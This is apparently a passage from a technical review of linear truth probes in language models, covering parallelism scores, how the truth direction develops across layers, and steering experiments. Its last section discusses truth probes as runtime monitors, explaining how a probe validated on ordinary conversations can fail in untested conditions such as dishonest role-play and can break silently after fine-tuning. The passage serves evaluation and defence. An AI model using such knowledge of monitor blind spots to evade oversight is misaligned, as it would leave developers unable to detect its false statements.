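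This is again the formula for the parallelism score (PS), where ‖t_P‖/‖t_G‖ corresponds to c in the running example. If the two components are not at right angles, the formula is not exact, but the sign of the cosine still depends only on which component is longer. A researcher can check for right angles by comparing the lengths of d₊ and d₋, which are equal only in that case.

Any two coding directions lie in a plane, so finding a two-dimensional truth subspace is not a discovery in itself. The account is informative if the same t_G and t_P apply to many topics and t_G is long enough relative to the noise to support a good probe.

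Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, with each fact written in all four forms. At layer 14, the cosine between the two coding directions was −0.415. With right angles, that makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G. On facts left out of the training data, the results were:

| Direction | Test statements | AUROC |
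|---|---|---|
| Fitted to affirmative statements | Affirmative | 0.981 |
| Fitted to affirmative statements | Negated | 0.079 |
| t_G | Negated | 0.954 |

A probe that had memorized Paris and France as a true pair would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true, so it would score below chance on negations even if the layer had no shared direction for association. Vicidomini's design prevents this by leaving facts out of training, which makes the AUROC of 0.079 good evidence that such a direction exists. The 0.954 is equally good evidence that the same layer has a general truth direction, even though a probe trained there on affirmative statements is nearly always wrong about negated ones.

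The reversal is stronger than the measured cosine would predict. If scores are Gaussian and both polarities have the same noise and the same separation between true and false statements, the two AUROCs for the affirmative direction imply a cosine of about −0.68. Sampling error could explain the difference, because it pulls a measured cosine toward zero. A larger separation among negated statements could also explain it.

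Vicidomini also found the main direction of the differences within pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, without using polarity labels. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P, which Vicidomini describes as recovering polarity without supervision. The formulas above predict this result, because the differences point along t_G + t_P or t_G − t_P and so vary most along the longer component. In a layer where t_G was longer, the same method would find t_G.

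### From association to truth across the layers

The two components change across the network's layers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple affirmative statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions. The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

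They also report how much of the "truth-related variance" lies along t_G and t_P. They do not define this quantity, except by saying that they follow Bürger and colleagues. If the shares are proportional to the squared lengths of t_G and t_P, and the two are at right angles, the shares can go straight into the formula:

| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −0.58 |
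| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | larger than t_P's | declining | positive |

At layer 7, the calculation gives (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58, an angle of about 126 degrees, which corresponds to a c of about 1.9 in the running example. This value depends on the two assumptions, but the sign change around layer 12 does not require right angles. The shares add up to only 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, so on this reading a good part of the truth-related variation lies outside the plane of t_G and t_P.

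A cosine of −0.58 is enough to produce an AUROC near 0 if the layer separates true from false clearly. Suppose that the true and false means are five standard deviations apart within each polarity. Then the AUROC on negated statements is

Φ( 5 × cosine / √2 )

This gives 0.02 for a cosine of −0.58, 0.5 for a cosine of 0 and 0.98 for a cosine of 0.58. A fairly gradual change in the lengths of t_G and t_P can therefore look like a sudden switch from total failure to near-perfect transfer.

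Marks and Tegmark saw the same order in principal component plots of LLaMA-2-13B. Statements about cities and their negations separated along opposite directions in early layers, roughly perpendicular directions at layer 12, and aligned directions in later layers. Results from two different models and methods therefore support the view of Poulis and colleagues that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the processing, and that association comes before truth. The depth of the crossover may vary, since t_P was still the longer component at layer 14 of Vicidomini's much smaller model.

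Poulis and colleagues are wrong about one detail, their conclusion that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. Association explains both why the probes separated true training statements from false ones and why they ranked the negated statements in reverse. Polarity can't explain either result, because the training statements were all affirmative and the negated statements also all share one polarity.

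Their curves also show that accuracy on affirmative statements is a poor basis for choosing a layer. Probes at layers 7 and 25 are both nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but the layer 7 probe misclassifies almost every negated statement, while the layer 25 probe transfers well.

### The model, the probe or the training data

Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failures to what probes learn. Bao and colleagues argue that the language model matters more. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements from each of six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The numbers of topics with an AUROC above 0.5, their standard for success, were:

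| Model | Base version | Chat or Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |

The models are in rough order of general ability, and the same probes fail on every topic in the weakest models but succeed on every topic in the strongest. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the type of probe made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the details of the classifier are not the main problem. It is also what one would expect if truth and association cannot be separated using the training data, since the same ambiguity would then affect every classifier.

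The threshold of 0.5 is low, since a nearly useless probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass. Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. A probe with a random direction would pass each topic half the time, so if the topics were independent, it would fail all six only once in 64 attempts. Failing on every topic therefore suggests that the weaker models rank negated statements in reverse, as they would if association dominated. The test may exaggerate this effect, because the same facts appear in training and testing and a probe can memorize them.

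Bao and colleagues also used only one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each group. This was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for the Instruct version. Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong at layer 12 of the Instruct version, so more than four topics might have passed at a later layer. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a consistent truth direction.

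Laubrock compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. Probes decoded the truth of negated statements at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training fixed the answers. Wrong answers about negations are therefore weak evidence that a model does not represent their truth. Post-training made little difference to transfer by Bao and colleagues' measure, since the base and chat versions differed on only one topic in one pair.

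These findings don't refute Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because the two studies differ in more than the model. Levinstein and Herrmann changed the topic along with the polarity, used much later layers and measured accuracy at the trained threshold. They also took activations at the last word of each statement, while Poulis and colleagues used the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last word sometimes vary mainly with the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China", for instance, group together.

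The version in which Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements seems to be stronger evidence against a general truth direction, since accuracy rose only to between 0.53 and 0.63. But the mixture was very uneven. For the test on scientific facts, the training data contained 550 negated statements about companies and about 16,000 affirmative statements. If a proportion q of the training statements are negated, and each polarity has equal numbers of true and false statements, a difference-of-means probe points along

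t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P

With 550 negations, q is about 0.03, so the probe keeps 93% of t_P. Given the component lengths implied at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe would rank negated statements better than chance only if q exceeded 0.37. Levinstein and Herrmann's neural networks could have learned a separate rule for negations, but they had few negated examples, all from one topic. The same layers could therefore still contain a usable general direction, despite the weak improvement.

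When half of the training statements are negated, t_P cancels out and the probe points along t_G. Marks and Tegmark paired statements with their negations for this reason. This cancellation may also explain why Bao and colleagues saw little benefit from a probe that Bürger and colleagues designed around the two directions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, that probe's outputs resembled those of an ordinary difference-of-means probe. Bao and colleagues had trained on affirmative and negated statements together for this comparison, so the ordinary probe would already have pointed close to t_G.

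## Does the model use the direction that the scores find?

A truth probe can work on new topics and on negated statements even if the model ignores the direction that the probe found. Three claims about a variable therefore need separate evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can recover the variable from the activations | Decoding accuracy |
| Transferable | A probe for the variable works in conditions absent from its training data | CCGP and PS |
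| Used | Later layers rely on this arrangement to produce the output | Experiments that change the activations |

A probe can transfer across conditions even when the model does not use the direction it finds. Suppose we add a fourth unit to the flat square that copies the truth value, so that the condition means are (a, b, 0, a), and later layers read only the first unit. A probe on the fourth unit is 98% accurate in every condition, and truth has a PS of 1, but setting that unit to zero would not change the model's answers.

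### Caveats from the monkey study

Bernardi and colleagues suggest teaching the animal a new cue for three of the four conditions in each context, then testing whether it applies the cue correctly to the fourth, because CCGP did not test the monkeys on anything new to them. A similar test for language models would fine-tune a model to answer "blim" to true affirmative statements and "tov" to false ones, then show it negated statements. If the model has learned to use the new words for truth, it will answer "blim" to "Paris is not in Japan". If it has learned to use them for whether the city and country are associated, it will answer "tov". This tests how the model itself generalizes, whereas CCGP tests a classifier that the researcher trained.

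They also caution that the monkeys could have inferred correctly using a huge look-up table of possible trial sequences, with no abstract representation of context. A language model doesn't have to memorize the table, because the earlier trials are in its prompt. In Zeng and Wang's task, deleting every earlier line that pairs the current pseudoword with the now-correct answer would stop the model from copying that answer, but a model that has learned that all the answers reverse together could still respond correctly.

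### Ways to test for use

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction separating one language from another, describes two common interventions. Steering adds a multiple of a unit direction d to the activation h. Ablation removes the variation along d:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

where μ is a mean activation. Another method, interchange, gives one text the value that a different text has along d:

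h′ = h + (d·h_source − d·h) d

Interchange keeps the value along d within its natural range, while steering can push it to values that never occur in ordinary text. Ablation can miss a direction that the model uses if the model then relies on another copy of the same information.

Any large shift in a model's activations can disturb the model, so *Steering the Language Axis* compares each shift with random shifts of the same size. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether shifting activations along a truth direction changes the log-probability of correct tokens more than that of random tokens.

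Such controls matter in practice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models toward saying they did not know the answers to trivia questions. Steering raised Qwen3.5-9B's abstentions by 30 percentage points on questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently. A random direction with the same effect on unrelated text raised them by 9 points.

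### Interventions along truth directions

Marks and Tegmark ran an early causal test on LLaMA-2. The prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third for the model to label. They added a probe's direction to the activations around the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. An effect of 0 means that the model's answer did not change, and 1 means that it treated the statement like one with the opposite truth value. Each cell gives the effect on false statements, then on true ones:

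| Model | Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| 13B | Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| 13B | Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 |
| 70B | Cities | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| 70B | Cities and their negations | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |

Across all the true-or-false training sets, the difference of means had the largest causal effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, even though the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Classification accuracy therefore predicted causal effect poorly.

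Part of the gap may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same score on that direction's probe as the average activation for true statements. For logistic regression, the push is therefore the difference of means projected onto the probe's weights. Its length is the length of that difference times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is shorter than the difference-of-means push unless the directions coincide.

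The same scaling may explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. When they added "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training set, the probes became more accurate on Spanish words, but the effects of the difference of means in the 13B model fell from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so pooling them cancels much of the difference and shortens the vector used in the intervention.

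Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at a fixed side effect, which they measured as the change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts strongly for the noise, and a very large λ gives the difference of means.

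The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But when used for steering on truthfulness, the best probe changed the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well. This is good evidence that the size of the steering intervention does not fully explain the gap. However, the truthfulness directions came from the same benchmark that Sadeghi and Becker used for testing, so the experiment does not show whether the effects carry over to other kinds of text.

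The square with correlated noise, where logistic regression used the score x − 0.8y, shows why a good probe can be a poor direction for steering. A push of length 1 along those weights moves x by only 0.78 and also moves y by 0.62 toward "negated". Subtracting 0.8y makes the probe better at detecting x, but it doesn't help a researcher change x.

PS compares differences of means, which usually steer a model better than directions chosen for classification. CCGP uses classification directions when it is computed with logistic regression or an SVM. Researchers who intervene on a direction should therefore state which kind they are testing.

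### Directional agreement and steering

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested whether the agreement between individual activation differences predicts how well their average steers the model. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. For 250 questions per set, they subtracted the activation for the non-matching answer from the activation for the matching one, then averaged these differences to get the set's steering vector.

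The agreement score is the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. An agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a parallelism score of about 0.25, using the conversion that Fournier and colleagues derived for word pairs. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering made the desired answer less likely. This happened on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of the questions for individual behaviours.

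This is the closest evidence that something like PS predicts a causal effect, but agreement cannot be the cause. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer thesis, notes that agreement depends on how the activations are paired, while the steering vector does not. Shuffling the pairs would therefore change the score without changing the vector or its effect.

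Agreement also correlated with how well the matching and non-matching answers separated along the steering vector, and this separation also predicted how well steering worked. The study does not show which of the two matters more. The answer words could also explain part of the result. If "Yes" matched a behaviour more often than "No", the differences would agree partly because they shared a word, and steering toward "Yes" would look like successful steering toward the behaviour.

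Steering vectors obtained from differently worded prompts for the same behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they steered about equally well on average. A low cosine similarity between two directions is therefore weak evidence that the model uses only one of them.

### Transfer without a causal effect

A probe can transfer because it has found a direction that nothing reads. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how ordinary least-squares regression can favour such directions. Along each principal component of the activations, a linear probe gives the weight

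covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of texts and λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a component with very little variance can receive a huge weight because of a tiny covariance with the target.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes for people's birth years on Llama-2-7B, then replaced the value of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's. If the model uses this direction, it should then predict the second person's decade of birth. The squared error was 13.7 for the unpenalized probe, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with the best penalty and 6.4 for a direction optimized for interventions.

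Emneby and colleagues found that the unpenalized probe had the lowest error when predicting birth years from activations, but this was partly overfitting, because they fit 4,096 weights to only 8,000 examples and tested on the training data. Overfitting to a sample cannot explain their result from a small transformer, where the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. There too, the unpenalized probe predicted best and interventions along its directions failed. They did not measure CCGP, but a low-variance direction could transfer well if its small covariance with the target recurred in every condition.

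A direction can also transfer because it tracks a correlate of the variable, and the model may use that correlate. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text classified truth poorly across their data sets, yet it changed the model's labels substantially. They tested it on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where likely statements are usually true. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would help separate truth from word association. A push toward truth should make "TRUE" more probable for both kinds of statement, whereas a push toward word association should make "TRUE" more probable for affirmative statements and "FALSE" more probable for negated ones.

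Whether a model seems to use a variable also depends on the behaviour the researcher measures. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine numbers to reach a target, backtracking at dead ends. By the end of the written solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers compared directions across token positions using a score equal to the average pairwise cosine. For differences of means, this is PS with position as the condition, and it was highest in the attention heads. No direction consistently improved the model's reasoning, even when the researchers optimized it to make correct answers more probable.

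This is strong evidence against a simple way to improve reasoning in that model, but weaker evidence that the model ignores the variable, because no constant vector can supply the particular arithmetic step that each problem needs. A better test would check whether pushing the model toward "the target is out of reach" makes it backtrack more often. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Pushing along a refusal direction changed how often a model refused, but pushing along a correctness direction had similar effects whichever way the push pointed, which suggests a general disturbance.

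### Real use with low transfer

Later layers may read a variable differently in each condition. On the tetrahedron (c = 1), truth has a PS of 0. Suppose later layers read truth from x + z in affirmative statements and from x − z in negated ones. A false negated statement is at (−1, −1, 1), so x − z is −2. Adding the affirmative coding direction, (2, 0, 2), leaves x − z at −2. Adding the negated one, (2, 0, −2), raises it to 2, the value for a true negated statement. If later layers instead read x alone in both conditions, adding either direction would change the answer. Steering each condition with its own coding direction and, separately, with the other's can therefore show whether later layers read truth differently in the two conditions, which PS alone cannot show.

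A later layer can also combine variables nonlinearly, for example by computing truth from separate axes for association and polarity, which a linear probe cannot do. To test this, a researcher could swap the polarity coordinate between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" and, separately, the association coordinate between statements about France and Japan. If the model uses both coordinates, either swap alone should reverse its answer.

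Ying and colleagues observed both mismatches when they steered Llama-8B along general and domain-specific truth directions. On factual questions, the general direction lowered the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.07 on average, while the domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05. These effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by 0.93 and 1.05. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also note that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which could make it a poor match for factual questions. Testing it on questions from each domain would show whether it lowers the correct answer's relative log-probability only on this benchmark.

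| Possibility | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads the direction | Interchange values along it between texts | The output stays the same |
| The direction tracks a correlate | Steer where the correlate and the variable disagree | The output follows the correlate |
| The readout differs between conditions | Steer each condition with its own coding direction and with another's | Only its own direction works |
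| The readout is nonlinear | Interchange each of the combined variables separately | Either change reverses the answer |

Experiments that change the geometry itself also need a carefully chosen outcome measure. Yang and colleagues removed a nonlinearity from Gemma 4 and measured probe accuracy, which shows how well information can be read from the activations, whereas Zeng and Wang trained for parallelism and then measured behaviour.

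### Monitoring with a probe trained on a few situations

A developer might use a truth probe to flag false statements while a model is running. This can work even if the model does not use the probe's direction, as long as the direction keeps tracking truth. However, high scores on the tested conditions do not limit the probe's error rate in other conditions.

Suppose the condition means are (a·e, b, 0), where e is +1 in ordinary conversations and −1 when a user asks the model to play a dishonest character. If all the test conversations are ordinary, the layer looks the same as the flat square, with a PS of 1 and a CCGP of 0.98 for truth. The same probe is 2% accurate in the dishonest-character conversations, which were not tested. Collecting more ordinary conversations would make the 98% estimate more precise without revealing this problem.

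Bounding the failure rate in new conditions requires an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones. If the tested conditions were a random sample of the situations in which the monitor will be used, six successes out of six would show, at 95% confidence, only that it fails in at most 39% of situations. Showing that it fails in fewer than 5% would take 59 successes in a row. The assumption of random sampling is doubtful, because developers choose conditions that they can think of and label, while users may look for ones that the developers missed. Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes failed on sycophantic lies, recommend training on diverse data but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

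A probe used for monitoring also needs testing after further training. If later layers use the probe's direction, moving it will tend to change the model's behaviour, which a developer may notice. If they don't, fine-tuning could move the direction and break the probe without visibly changing the model's answers. A developer should therefore retest the probe on labelled examples after each update, even when the answers look the same.
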